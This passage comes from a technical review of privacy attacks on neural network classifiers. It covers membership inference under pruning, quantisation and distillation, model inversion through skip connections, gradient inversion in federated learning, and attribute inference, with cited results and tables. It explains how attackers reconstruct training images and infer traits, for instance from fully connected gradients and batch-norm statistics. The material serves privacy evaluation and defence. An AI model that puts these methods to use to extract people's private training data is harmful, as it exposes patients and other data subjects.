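Here ‖g‖ is the length of the feature vector g, θ_i is the angle between g and w_i, and b_i is a constant. The angles largely determine which label gets the highest score. A longer feature vector widens the differences between scores, which makes the network more confident.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Fang and Kim found that non-members with longer feature vectors tended to lie further from the decision boundary, but they found no such relationship for members. They conjecture that the network uses length as a shortcut during training, which makes the training pictures easier to classify without improving the direction of their vectors.

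Their remedy replaces the final layer with a module that keeps the length between two limits, r₁ and r₂:

- If ‖g‖ is below r₁, the module stretches the vector to length r₁.
- If ‖g‖ is above r₂, the module shrinks it to length r₂.
- Otherwise the vector stays as it is.

With limits of 5 and 6, for example, a vector of length 12 shrinks to 6 and one of length 3 grows to 5, and neither changes direction. The module also rescales the final layer's weights to a fixed overall size, because the network could otherwise restore the lost differences by making the weights larger.

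Fang and Kim tested the module on MobileNetV3 (a successor to MobileNetV2), ResNet-18 and VGG-11. Their attackers knew about the defence and trained reference models with it. The table gives the AUC of the modified-entropy attack.

| Data and network | Accuracy gap, ordinary | Attack AUC, ordinary | Accuracy gap, with module | Attack AUC, with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV3 | 25.2 | 0.736 | 25.4 | 0.718 |
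| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 29.7 | 0.864 | 28.6 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 23.5 | 0.749 | 24.3 | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV3 | 39.5 | 0.724 | 37.5 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 41.9 | 0.840 | 35.0 | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 46.2 | 0.831 | 45.1 | 0.804 |

The ordinary networks also provide evidence that design matters. On CIFAR-10, all three fitted every training picture, but the attack AUC was 0.115 higher on ResNet-18 than on VGG-11. The difference in their accuracy gaps would account for only about 0.03 of that 0.115. MobileNetV3 was about as exposed as VGG-11, which matches the order that He and colleagues' figures suggest for MobileNetV2, VGG-11 and the ResNets. On CIFAR-100, however, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 were almost equally exposed, as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

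The module lowered the attack AUC in all six cases and reduced test accuracy by less than one point. The drop in AUC was usually small. The largest drop, on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, came partly from a weaker fit, because training accuracy fell from 100% to 93%. On the same network, the AUC of an attack that trains a neural network on the target's outputs fell from 0.87 to exactly 0.50, which is chance level. That attack probably failed to train, since two others still reached 0.73 and 0.77. Fang and Kim did not test LiRA or measure the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, so the module's effect on the most exposed records is unknown.

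The module did not help a small fully connected network trained on the Purchase100 shopping data, where the modified-entropy attack's AUC rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.578. Fang and Kim attribute this to the network's low capacity and suggest that the module works by using a larger network's spare capacity to improve privacy.

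## Whether shrinking a trained network reduces what it reveals

Fang and Kim changed the last stage of a network and left its size almost unchanged. Developers more often shrink a trained network so that it fits on a phone or costs less to run. Moderate compression changes a single network's leakage only slightly, which is evidence against the view that leakage depends on a network's capacity at release. If it did, compressing a large network should make it leak less, just as a shallow CNN trained from scratch leaks less than a ResNet. Publishing the compressed version next to the original can expose far more than either version alone.

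### When each method uses the training data

Pruning sets the least important parameters to zero, usually those with the smallest absolute values. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, and structured pruning removes whole filters, which speeds up the network more on ordinary hardware. Choosing weights by size requires no data. But pruning lowers accuracy, so developers normally fine-tune the remaining weights on the original training data.

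Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. With b bits, a parameter can take 2^b values. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are 0.008 apart at 8 bits, 0.13 at 4 bits and 0.67 at 2 bits. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished network and uses at most a small calibration set, often drawn from the training data. Quantisation-aware training continues training with the rounding in place, so the network is trained on the training set again.

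Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The student often trains on the teacher's training records, with the teacher's probabilities as targets. If it trains on other records, the original data can still influence it through the teacher.

### The dispute over pruning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed pruning as a defence in *Against Membership Inference Attack*. They pruned each network repeatedly during training, at a range of levels, and trained a neural network to attack each pruned network. They then kept the pruning level at which the attack's gain was smallest.

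| Data and network | Weights before and after (millions) | Test accuracy before and after | Attack accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 13.8 → 1.0 | 91.3% → 91.4% | 62.0% → 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 3.5 → 0.3 | 90.1% → 86.1% | 62.8% → 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13.8 → 1.0 | 64.8% → 66.9% | 67.6% → 58.6% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 3.5 → 0.3 | 64.1% → 57.7% | 66.2% → 62.7% |
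| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 11.2 → 1.1 | 73.5% → 74.1% | 69.9% → 63.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 11.2 → 3.5 | 69.8% → 69.3% | 66.2% → 61.3% |

Pruning lowered attack accuracy in every case. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 kept their test accuracy, while the already compact MobileNetV2 lost 4 to 6 points. The gap between training and test accuracy explains little of the drop in attack accuracy. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16's gap shrank only from 8.4 to 7.8 points, which would lower the gap attack's accuracy by 0.3 points, but the measured drop was 3 points. Wang and colleagues found that the pruned network was less certain about its training images, which probably accounts for most of the rest.

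In *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, Yuan and Zhang (2022) trained networks including ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 on seven data sets. They removed 50% to 90% of the parameters by four methods and fine-tuned the resulting 255 pruned networks on the same training data. Most of the pruned networks that matched their original's accuracy were easier to attack than the original.

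Yuan and Zhang used a new attack called SAMIA, which trains a small transformer on the target's probabilities, the true label, and how much the probabilities change when the attacker adds a little noise to the picture. On CIFAR-10, SAMIA had an AUC of 0.755 against a ResNet-18 with 70% of its parameters removed. However, they compared SAMIA on the pruned networks with a simple confidence threshold on the originals, so some of the apparent increase in leakage may come from the stronger attack.

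*CompLeak* (Li, Gao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), a later study, allows a fairer comparison. It applies the same attacks to original and pruned versions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the same way as Yuan and Zhang's.

| Attack on ResNet-18 | Original | 60% pruned | 70% pruned | 80% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold, balanced accuracy | 65.5% | 68.3% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 61.7% |
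| SAMIA, balanced accuracy | 68.9% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 71.8% | 70.2% |
| SAMIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

SAMIA scored 2.9 points higher on the 80%-pruned network than on the original, so pruning did make the average picture easier to identify here. Comparing SAMIA on the pruned network with a loss threshold on the original gives a rise of 6.3 points, which overstates the effect of pruning because the attacks differ. At a 0.1% false positive rate, SAMIA identified slightly fewer members after pruning, but both rates were too low for the difference to mean much.

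The remaining disagreement is largely explained by how much the original network overfitted. Li and colleagues pruned 80% of the parameters from two ResNet-18s that had both reached 99% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gap between training and test accuracy was 29 points for one network and 10 points for the other.

| Accuracy gap of the original | Attack | Balanced accuracy, original | Balanced accuracy, pruned |
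|---|---|---|---|
| 29 points | Classifier trained on the probabilities | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| 29 points | Loss threshold | 65.5% | 68.8% |
| 10 points | Classifier trained on the probabilities | 60.3% | 57.8% |
| 10 points | Loss threshold | 61.0% | 60.5% |

Pruning increased leakage from the heavily overfitted network, which had a 29-point gap between training and test accuracy, and reduced it for the network with the smaller gap. Yuan and Zhang's networks, like the heavily overfitted one, were trained on only 13,500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Wang and colleagues' VGG-16 had a gap of 8.4 points, so their result matches that of the network with the smaller gap.

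Retraining a pruned network also affects what it reveals. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned ResNet-18 on 10% of its training pictures, an attack was right 62.1% of the time on those pictures and 56.8% on the others. With 90% of the pictures, the figures were 59.6% and 57.4%. The pictures used in fine-tuning were therefore the most exposed, especially when there were few of them. Yuan and Zhang's defence adds a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the network's ranked probabilities similar for different pictures. It brought attack accuracy down to around 50% in most tests, though attackers who copied the defence in their reference models did better.

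Wang and colleagues also selected the pruning level that revealed the least to the attacker, while Yuan and Zhang reported every level they tried. Pruning can therefore work as a defence when developers tune it for privacy, but pruning only for speed may not give the same protection.

### Attacking several versions at once

Companies often publish one network in several sizes. The model-sharing site Hugging Face, for example, hosts MobileNetV2 at full precision and at 8 bits. Li and colleagues tested what an attacker gains from such collections. They compressed networks using pruning, 8-bit quantisation-aware training and weight clustering, which makes groups of similar weights share one value. Their attacker sees the output probabilities, knows the architecture and compression settings, and can build reference models from data similar to the training data.

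An attacker with only one compressed network usually learned about as much as from the original. On a VGG-16 trained on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with small pictures, RMIA was right 66.9% of the time. This changed to 67.4% after removing 60% of the parameters, 64.6% after removing 90%, and 66.4% after quantisation to 8 bits. Against a MobileNetV2 trained on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, SAMIA's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 50.1% after 70% pruning, but a simpler attack still reached 60%, so the pruned network was less private than SAMIA's result suggests.

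An attacker who has access to both the original network and one compressed version sends the same picture to each, and trains a classifier on the two sets of probabilities and the true label. Li and colleagues found that compression changed the outputs more for members of the training set than for non-members, so the size of the change gives the attacker extra evidence of membership. The comparison below uses a random forest classifier throughout.

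| Data and network | Compression | Original alone | Compressed alone | Both together | TPR at 0.1% FPR, original alone | TPR at 0.1% FPR, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 70% pruned | 68.7% | 71.4% | 72.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Mini-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70% pruned | 57.7% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 0.9% | 40.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 70% pruned | 59.2% | 59.2% | 83.9% | 1.5% | 41.7% |
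| Mini-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 8 bits | 59.2% | 59.3% | 90.3% | 1.5% | 80.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 70% pruned | 62.2% | 60.1% | 82.7% | 4.8% | 24.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 8 bits | 62.2% | 60.9% | 97.0% | 4.8% | 62.9% |

The gain depends far more on the data than on the network. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 became much easier to attack on Mini-ImageNet, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, where attacking the original and compressed VGG-16 together gave 62.4%, against 61.8% for the original alone. Li and colleagues suggest that more complex data produce larger differences between members and non-members after compression. Compression and retraining may also change a network's outputs more on pictures it has not fully learned. Their main CIFAR networks had learned nearly every training picture, while those for Mini-ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet had reached only 92% and 79% training accuracy.

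Some of the gain comes from having a second network. As a control, Li and colleagues paired the original VGG-16 with uncompressed copies trained with different settings. The attack reached at most 72.7% with these copies and about 84% with a pruned version, so roughly half of the gain over a single network did not require compression. The copies helped less at a 0.1% false positive rate, where the attack found at most 16.6% of members, compared with 42% with the pruned version.

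Giving the attacker more versions improved the attack further. With the original VGG-16 and four pruned versions, the attack was right 94.8% of the time and found 61.3% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. With the original and eight versions from all three methods, those figures rose to 98.8% and 95.7%. With the same eight versions but not the original, they were only 71.4% and 8.8%. Withholding the original removed most of the gain, though the results were still better than RMIA's with the original alone (66.9% and 3.4%).

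### Fewer bits per parameter

In CompLeak, reducing precision to 8 bits barely changed the leakage of a single network. Two studies tested lower precision. *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied post-training quantisation to ResNet-18s, using 1,024 training pictures for calibration, and attacked them with LiRA, using 64 reference models. It compared networks with 4, 2 and 1.58 bits per weight. The last figure is the base-2 logarithm of 3, because each weight can take only three values.

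Quantizing the weights to 4 bits left accuracy and leakage close to those of the full-precision network. On CIFAR-100, the LiRA attack on the full-precision network identified 37.7% of training-set members at a 0.1% false positive rate. With a method that learns whether to round each weight up or down, the attack's success rate fell to 22.0% at 2 bits and 0.3% at 1.58 bits. Test accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4% at 1.58 bits. A method that adjusts whole blocks of layers together kept 67.6% accuracy, but leakage varied widely between the resulting networks.

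These figures may overstate the protection that quantisation gives. In the comparison of architectures, Zhang, Qu and colleagues describe quantising the target network but not the reference models. That mismatch probably weakened the LiRA attack, and an attacker who quantised the reference models in the same way might do better.

The trade-off between accuracy and leakage also held for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, although DenseNet-121 lost the most accuracy. The trade-off depended partly on which layers had low precision, not only on the total number of bits. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 1.58-bit ResNet-18 was 26 points less accurate than the original, and giving its final layer 8 bits reduced the gap to 5.6 points. Leakage rose but stayed below that of the 2-bit networks without an 8-bit final layer, which were also less accurate.

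Fu, Li and Wang (*Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) tested six quantisation methods and eight attacks, quantising both the weights and the numbers passing between layers. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the RMIA attack was right 87.1% of the time at full precision and between 81.4% and 87.0% at 4 bits under five of the six methods. On a MobileNetV2 trained on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to between 53.4% and 65.8%.

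Coarse weights may harm MobileNetV2 more because it has fewer of them, and at 4 bits it generally lost more accuracy than ResNet-18. But the two networks were trained on different data, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone. Fu and colleagues attribute it to the outputs for members and non-members, which moved closer together in MobileNetV2 and stayed apart in ResNet-18. Most of the attacks use those outputs, so this describes why the attacks failed more than it explains what quantisation did to the network.

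At 2 bits, most attacks performed close to chance, but some of the networks had also become useless as classifiers. With two of the methods, ResNet-18 classified only about 1% of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly, which is what guessing would achieve.

Attacking models quantized with every method and at every precision takes a lot of computation. In *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2025) derive a measure of how secure a post-training quantization method should be against the strongest possible attack. Their analysis applies in the limit of very large training sets.

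### Distilling into a smaller network

Unlike pruning and quantisation, distillation starts with new parameters for the student, but the student can still inherit information about the teacher's training records. Membership is harder to define for the student, and *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) counts every record that trained the teacher as training data for the student too.

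Experiments with language models support this broad definition. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which the student writes a text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment. The teacher also receives private records that help it judge the text. The researchers sampled new texts from the student and compared its probabilities with the highest ones given by reference models trained without a particular record. Students exposed which records the teacher had received, even when the usual test, the student's loss on a fixed reference answer, gave little sign of it.

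This is a reason not to assume that a student is free of its teacher's private training data, but it does not show how much a small image classifier distilled from a large ResNet would leak. Such a student might be trained directly on the teacher's training images, and a single label carries much less information than a text.

### Capacity during training and at release

Many compressed networks can still fit their training data. Wang and colleagues pruned 93% of the weights from a VGG-16, and the pruned network classified 99.2% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly. Removing most of a network's parameters can therefore reduce its capacity to fit those pictures only slightly, so moderate pruning is a weak test of whether capacity causes leakage.

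Comparing the pruned VGG-16 with the unpruned MobileNetV2 is a better test of parameter count as a guide to exposure, and it shows that the count is a poor guide. The pruned VGG-16 had 1.0 million weights, less than a third of MobileNetV2's 3.5 million. It was also slightly more accurate, and the attack was 3.7 points less successful on it. Before pruning, VGG-16 had four times as many weights as MobileNetV2 but was about equally exposed.

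Extreme compression reduces leakage, which fits the capacity view. But it usually also reduces accuracy and the gap between training and test performance, so the result fits the gap view too. The most promising evidence that capacity has a separate effect comes from the 1.58-bit networks that kept most of their accuracy, but their leakage varied from run to run and the attack on them may have been too weak.

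Compression happens after a large network has had the chance to memorise its training records, so it tests how much capacity the network needs to keep that information, which may be less than it needed to learn it. Tan and colleagues found that regularisation during training changes the relation between size and leakage, and pruning a finished network does not replace that regularisation. A more direct test would be to train a network from scratch with only the connections that survived pruning, to the same accuracy as the pruned network, and attack both. If the pruned network leaked more, the difference would come from its history as a large network and its retraining, since both networks would have the same capacity at release.

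## Whether other privacy attacks rank architectures the same way

In membership inference, the attacker already holds the record. Three other attacks try to recover information that the attacker lacks, and each needs different access:

- Model inversion reconstructs what a class looks like. In a face recognition network each class is one person, so the result is a portrait. The attacker usually needs the trained network's parameters and some public pictures of other people.
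- Gradient inversion reconstructs training pictures from the updates that participants send to a server in federated learning, where several parties train one network without pooling their data.
- Attribute inference reveals a trait, such as race, that the network does not report. The attacker needs the network's internal representation of a picture and some labelled examples of the trait.

Other privacy attacks do not rank networks the way membership inference does. VGG networks and ResNets leak membership about equally, but ResNets are much easier to attack with model inversion.

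### Shortcuts and model inversion

Most recent model inversion attacks use a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers w into a realistic picture G(w). The attacker passes the picture to the target network T and adjusts w to raise the probability of the chosen class y, which means minimising

L(w) = −log P_T(y | G(w))

Each adjustment follows the gradient of L, which the attacker computes backwards from the network's answer, through every layer, to w. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, suspected that shortcuts help the attacker by carrying this gradient. A residual block with input z_i and convolutions g_i has the output z_i + g_i(z_i), so the gradient at its input is

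∂L/∂z_i = ∂L/∂z_{i+1} + ∂L/∂z_{i+1} × ∂g_i/∂z_i

The first term passes through the shortcut unchanged. Without the shortcut, only the second term remains, and the convolutions can weaken or distort it.

Koh and colleagues isolated the effect of shortcuts by removing them from one stage of a network at a time and training the altered network with the same settings as the original. They trained mostly on FaceScrub, which contains photographs of 530 people, and the attack used a generator trained on other faces. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person.

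Removing shortcuts also makes a network a worse classifier, which could by itself lower attack accuracy. Yuheng Zhang and others argued in 2020 that accurate classifiers are easier to invert, because the attack exploits a strong link between a person's features and the label. Koh and colleagues therefore compared the versions with and without shortcuts at points in training where they classified about equally well.

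At equal accuracy, removing the last stage's shortcuts lowered attack accuracy by about 10 to 15 points on ResNets and on EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network. On DenseNets it fell by 30 to 35 points. Three other inversion attacks on a ResNet-type network gave the same result, as did an experiment with photographs of dogs. The finished networks show the cost in classification accuracy:

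| Network | Accuracy, original | Attack accuracy, original | Accuracy, no last-stage shortcuts | Attack accuracy, no last-stage shortcuts | Accuracy, weakened shortcuts | Attack accuracy, weakened shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 94.7% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 71.9% | 94.2% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 94.9% | 83.0% | 92.4% | 58.7% | 93.8% | 71.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.4% | 86.5% | 93.0% | 65.0% | 93.8% | 70.7% |
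| DenseNet-121 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 86.9% | 24.5% | 91.7% | 56.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.3% | 77.2% | 72.1% | 6.8% | 93.0% | 61.0% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 49.4% | – | – | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 93.5% | 55.6% | – | – | – | – |

The weakened version keeps the last stage's shortcuts but multiplies their signal by 0.2 in ResNets, and passes on only 1% of the earlier channels in DenseNets. It recovers much of the lost accuracy but loses much of the protection. A third design trains with all the shortcuts for 5 passes through the data and without the last stage's shortcuts for the other 95 passes. On ResNet-101 it reached 94.2% accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 77.3% of the time.

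Koh and colleagues rank defences by the drop in attack accuracy divided by the drop in classification accuracy. A defence that barely lowers classification accuracy can therefore rank highly even if it protects little. The third design ranks best for ResNet-34 by this measure, although 81.7% of the attacks still succeed. An older defence, which penalises dependence between a network's input and output during training, cut attack success to 46.3% at 91.1% classification accuracy.

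VGG-16, which has no shortcuts, was more accurate and harder to invert than any of the ResNets without last-stage shortcuts. This fits the hypothesis that shortcuts make a network easier to invert. Size does not explain these results, because VGG-16 in its usual form has by far the most parameters of these networks, while ResNet-34, the smallest of the ResNets, was the easiest to invert. However, VGG and ResNet differ in more than their shortcuts.

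### Why the last stage matters and RepVGG does not help

The attacker's gradient starts at the network's output and passes through the last stage first, so any damage there affects the gradient in every earlier layer. On the altered ResNet-101, the attack still found images that the network assigned to the target person with probability close to 1, but many of them did not resemble that person.

The order of the stages is less certain for ResNet-34. Koh and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 71.9% without last-stage shortcuts in one place and 80.6% in another. Removing the stage 2 shortcuts lowered attack accuracy to 77.9%, so they would be more important than the last-stage shortcuts if the 80.6% figure is correct. Koh and colleagues did not test stage 3 because removing its shortcuts severely reduced classification accuracy.

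Transformers also lose a lot of accuracy without their later shortcuts, so Koh and colleagues removed only those in the first stage. On MaxViT, which combines convolution with attention, attack accuracy fell from 80.8% to 25.2%, while classification accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.1%. People comparing reconstructions from the two versions judged the original network's to be the better likeness 69.5% of the time.

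Removing shortcuts after training does not undo their effect on the attack, because that effect comes from what the network learns with them. RepVGG trains with three parallel branches in each block: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and a shortcut. After training, the developer merges the branches into a single 3×3 convolution, which leaves a plain network like VGG. The merged layer computes exactly the same function, so the network keeps its accuracy and the attacker follows the same gradients. For example, if the branches compute 3z, 2z and z, the merged layer computes 6z, and the gradient is 6 in both forms. On RepVGG-A0, the attack succeeded 85.2% of the time before merging and 86.1% afterwards.

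### What an update reveals in federated learning

Hospitals that cannot share patient records can still train a network together. Each computes gradients on its own records and sends them to a server, which combines them and returns an updated network. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers trained a network this way to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might expose patients through gradient inversion, and the pilot did not continue. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) cites this case as a reason to establish when the attack works.

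The usual attacker is a server that follows the rules but studies the updates. It starts from random noise x, computes the gradient that x would produce, and changes x until this gradient points in the same direction as the real one, g*. In the version of Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, the attacker minimises

1 − cos(g(x), g*) + α × TV(x)

where TV, the total variation, penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels.

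An attacker can recover the inputs to a fully connected layer without such a search. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. The gradient for each weight equals the gradient for the bias times that weight's input, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. If the bias gradient is 0.5 and two weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.4, the inputs were 0.2 and 0.8. When several pictures activate the same unit, the attacker gets a blend of them.

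In a convolutional classifier, this exposes the features entering the final layers, not the picture itself. The features that reach VGG's fully connected layers still show where things are in the picture, while a ResNet averages that information away. VGG should therefore give such attacks more information, but none of the gradient inversion studies discussed here tested a VGG network.

Newer attacks still exploit fully connected layers. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) used the relation between gradients and inputs at each of these layers to guide the search, which substantially improved some reconstructions. *ARES* (2026) reviews attacks in which the server does not follow the training protocol. Some add a layer to the network, which participants might notice, and others misuse an existing fully connected layer.

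### Width and depth in gradient inversion

Even a plain CNN with 0.3 million parameters sends about a hundred times as many gradients as the 3,072 values in a CIFAR picture, so a small network does not protect the picture by sending too few numbers. Width still affects the attack, however. When Geiping and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 from 16 to 128 channels, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the reconstructions rose from 19 to almost 23 decibels, which corresponds to about 2.5 times less squared error. The attacker had to make several attempts to benefit, because results on wide networks varied more.

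Geiping and colleagues also compared a small, shallow CNN with a ResNet on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. After training, the reconstructions had an average PSNR of 18.1 on the small CNN and 14.0 on the ResNet, so the small network was more exposed. Before training, the ResNet was more exposed, with an average of 19.8 compared with 18.0 for the small CNN. They found that depth gave little protection, and they reconstructed recognisable ImageNet pictures from a trained ResNet-152.

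Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same attack in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* but reached a different conclusion about depth. On CIFAR-100, reconstructions got worse from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, and a single picture was harder to recover through ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 through ResNet-18. They suggest that the attacker's search gets stuck more often in complicated networks, and they advise developers to use such networks. If that explanation is right, more attempts might recover some of the lost quality, and depth would make the attack take more work without guaranteeing privacy.

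They also found trained networks harder to attack than untrained ones, because different pictures produce more similar gradients after training. In membership inference, by contrast, leakage grows as training continues. Their upper bound on the reconstruction error contains a term proportional to the square root of the batch size times the number of pixel values. This term becomes 7 times as large when pictures grow from 32 to 224 pixels a side, and 8 times as large when a batch grows from 1 to 64. However, the proof assumes a strongly convex objective, with a single lowest point, which attacks on real networks do not have.

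### Attention, activation and normalisation layers

Zhang and colleagues also ran gradient inversion on their matched pairs of ResNets and transformers. On CIFAR-10, the average squared error was 1.33 on ResNet-50 and 0.007 on Swin-T, so the attack failed on ResNet-50 and reproduced the picture almost exactly on Swin-T. The larger pair gave nearly the same results (1.26 and 0.006). To find out which parts of a transformer reveal the picture, they gave the attacker the gradients of one kind of layer at a time.

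| Gradients available to the attacker | ViT-B, parameters (millions) | ViT-B, PSNR | Swin-T, parameters (millions) | Swin-T, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.65 | 43.7 | 27.51 | 36.2 |
| First layers | 0.59 | 67.4 | 0.01 | 34.4 |
| Attention | 28.34 | 39.6 | 8.64 | 17.7 |
| Fully connected layers in the blocks | 56.66 | 37.0 | 18.82 | 17.1 |
| Normalisation | 0.05 | 36.6 | 0.03 | 16.7 |
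| Final layers | 0.01 | 19.0 | 0.01 | 11.7 |

Zhang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that attention layers cause significant leakage. On ViT-B, attention gave slightly better reconstructions than the fully connected and normalisation layers, but the difference was about as large as the variation between pictures. On Swin-T, attention alone gave poor reconstructions. In both networks, the first layers, which cut the picture into patches, revealed far more than attention despite having very few parameters.

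There is stronger evidence that the position of the activation layers matters. In a standard ResNet block, a ReLU comes after the shortcut rejoins the main path. Zhang and colleagues found that removing this layer helped the attacker more than removing either of the other two in the block. Valadi and colleagues compared the standard ResNet-18 with a "pre-activation" version of the same depth, width and capacity, which has no ReLU at that point and normalises before each convolution. The attack recovered recognisable pictures from the pre-activation version but nothing meaningful from the standard one.

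Valadi and colleagues also strengthened the attack by using batch normalisation's running averages, which federated clients often share with the server. With the default settings, each new average is 90% the old one and 10% the current batch's mean, so the server can calculate that mean as 10 times the new average minus 9 times the old. Even so, the attack failed on the standard ResNet-18 when clients trained normally. It succeeded when clients used fixed averages during training, which simplifies the relation between picture and gradient but is not normal practice.

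In Valadi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, images were easy to reconstruct from Swin-T but hard to reconstruct from ViT-B and ConvNeXt-T. Zhang and colleagues, however, reconstructed images well from all three. For ConvNeXt-T, the first layer may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues kept its 4×4 patches, one of the features they found to increase leakage, while Valadi and colleagues replaced them with overlapping 3×3 filters, which raised classification accuracy by about 13 points.

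On full-sized ImageNet images, Valadi and colleagues recovered partial structure from Swin-T and almost nothing from four other modern networks. With a batch of two images, the attack also failed on Swin-T. They tested only one image per setting and did not give the attacker a generator trained on similar images, which can make these attacks much stronger. They also exclude the small, low-resolution CNNs common in medical imaging from their reassuring conclusion, because these resemble the networks they attacked successfully. A small CNN that leaks little membership information may therefore still expose images through its updates.

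### Attribute inference

A network trained for one purpose often learns other things about its inputs. In attribute inference, an attacker exploits this by training a small classifier to predict a trait of the person in a picture from the network's internal representation of it. The attack can work even if the person was not in the training data, so preventing memorisation does not necessarily prevent it.

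Zhang and colleagues trained networks to classify gender in 5,000 photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and then tried to infer race. They report accuracy and macro-F1, a score that gives every group equal weight. An attack that mostly guesses the largest group can have high accuracy but will have a low macro-F1.

| Network | Gender accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
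| ResNet-50 | 66.7% | 68.5% | 0.375 |
| ResNet-101 | about 65% | 62.9% | 0.426 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 61.9% | 65.0% | 0.404 |
| Swin-T | 65.9% | 73.1% | 0.553 |
| Swin-S | about 65% | 73.7% | 0.554 |
| MViTv2-T | 61.5% | 69.1% | 0.488 |
| ConvNeXt-T | not reported | 72.0% | 0.547 |

The transformers were more exposed than the convolutional networks of similar size, most clearly in macro-F1. ConvNeXt-T was nearly as exposed as Swin-T although it has no attention, so attention cannot be the whole cause here either. Doubling the ResNet's size lowered the attack's accuracy but raised its macro-F1, so size had no clear effect.

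The gender classifiers were weak, with accuracies of only 62% to 67% on a two-way choice. A well-trained face classifier might store quite different information, so the ranking may not carry over to networks that people would use.

### Design features under the four attacks

The membership column draws on the comparisons in the earlier sections. "One study" marks results that no second study discussed here has tested.

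| Feature | Membership inference | Model inversion | Gradient inversion | Attribute inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More channels per layer | Raises exposure, unless training stops early | No test | Raises exposure (one study) | No test |
| More layers | No consistent effect | No consistent effect (one study) | Studies disagree | Mixed (one study) |
| Shortcuts | No consistent difference between VGG and ResNet | Raise exposure (one study) | No separate test | No separate test |
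| Transformer instead of convolutional network | Raises exposure from scratch, mixed after pretraining | MaxViT about as exposed as ResNets (one study) | Studies disagree | Raises exposure (one study) |
| Patch-based first layer, fewer activations, layer normalisation | Raise exposure (one study) | No test | Raise exposure in one study, but ConvNeXt-T resisted in another | Raise exposure (one study) |
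| ReLU after the shortcut rejoins | No test | No test | Lowers exposure (two studies) | No test |

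## Choosing and testing a network for sensitive data

No design in these comparisons leaks least under every attack, and the ranking of networks changes with the data and the training recipe. A hospital that wants to share a classifier trained on its patients' records therefore has to test candidate networks on those records. The tests can take days of computation, so the hospital should first ask whether learning that someone was in the training data would harm that person.

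### How serious the threat is

Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference is a weak threat for most classifiers. Suppose an attacker knows a man's age, sex and postcode, and finds that a record with these values was in the training data. If the data cover only a sample of the population, the record may belong to another man with the same values, so the target can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover everyone, as a census does, the attacker already knows that the man is included.

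They also set four conditions for the attack itself and checked 13 published attacks against them, in 61 combinations of attack and data set. The number that met each condition was:

- **Little overfitting** (an accuracy gap of at most 10 points): 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge.
- **A competitive target** (test accuracy within 5% of the best published result): 12 of 50 combinations.
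- **Reliable accusations** (at least 95% correct when one candidate in ten is a member): 16 of 61 combinations.
- **Affordable computation** (at most one extra model, and a simple decision rule): 5 of 13 attacks.

No combination met all four. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is usually not worth the loss of accuracy, especially in medicine, where they warn that even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences.

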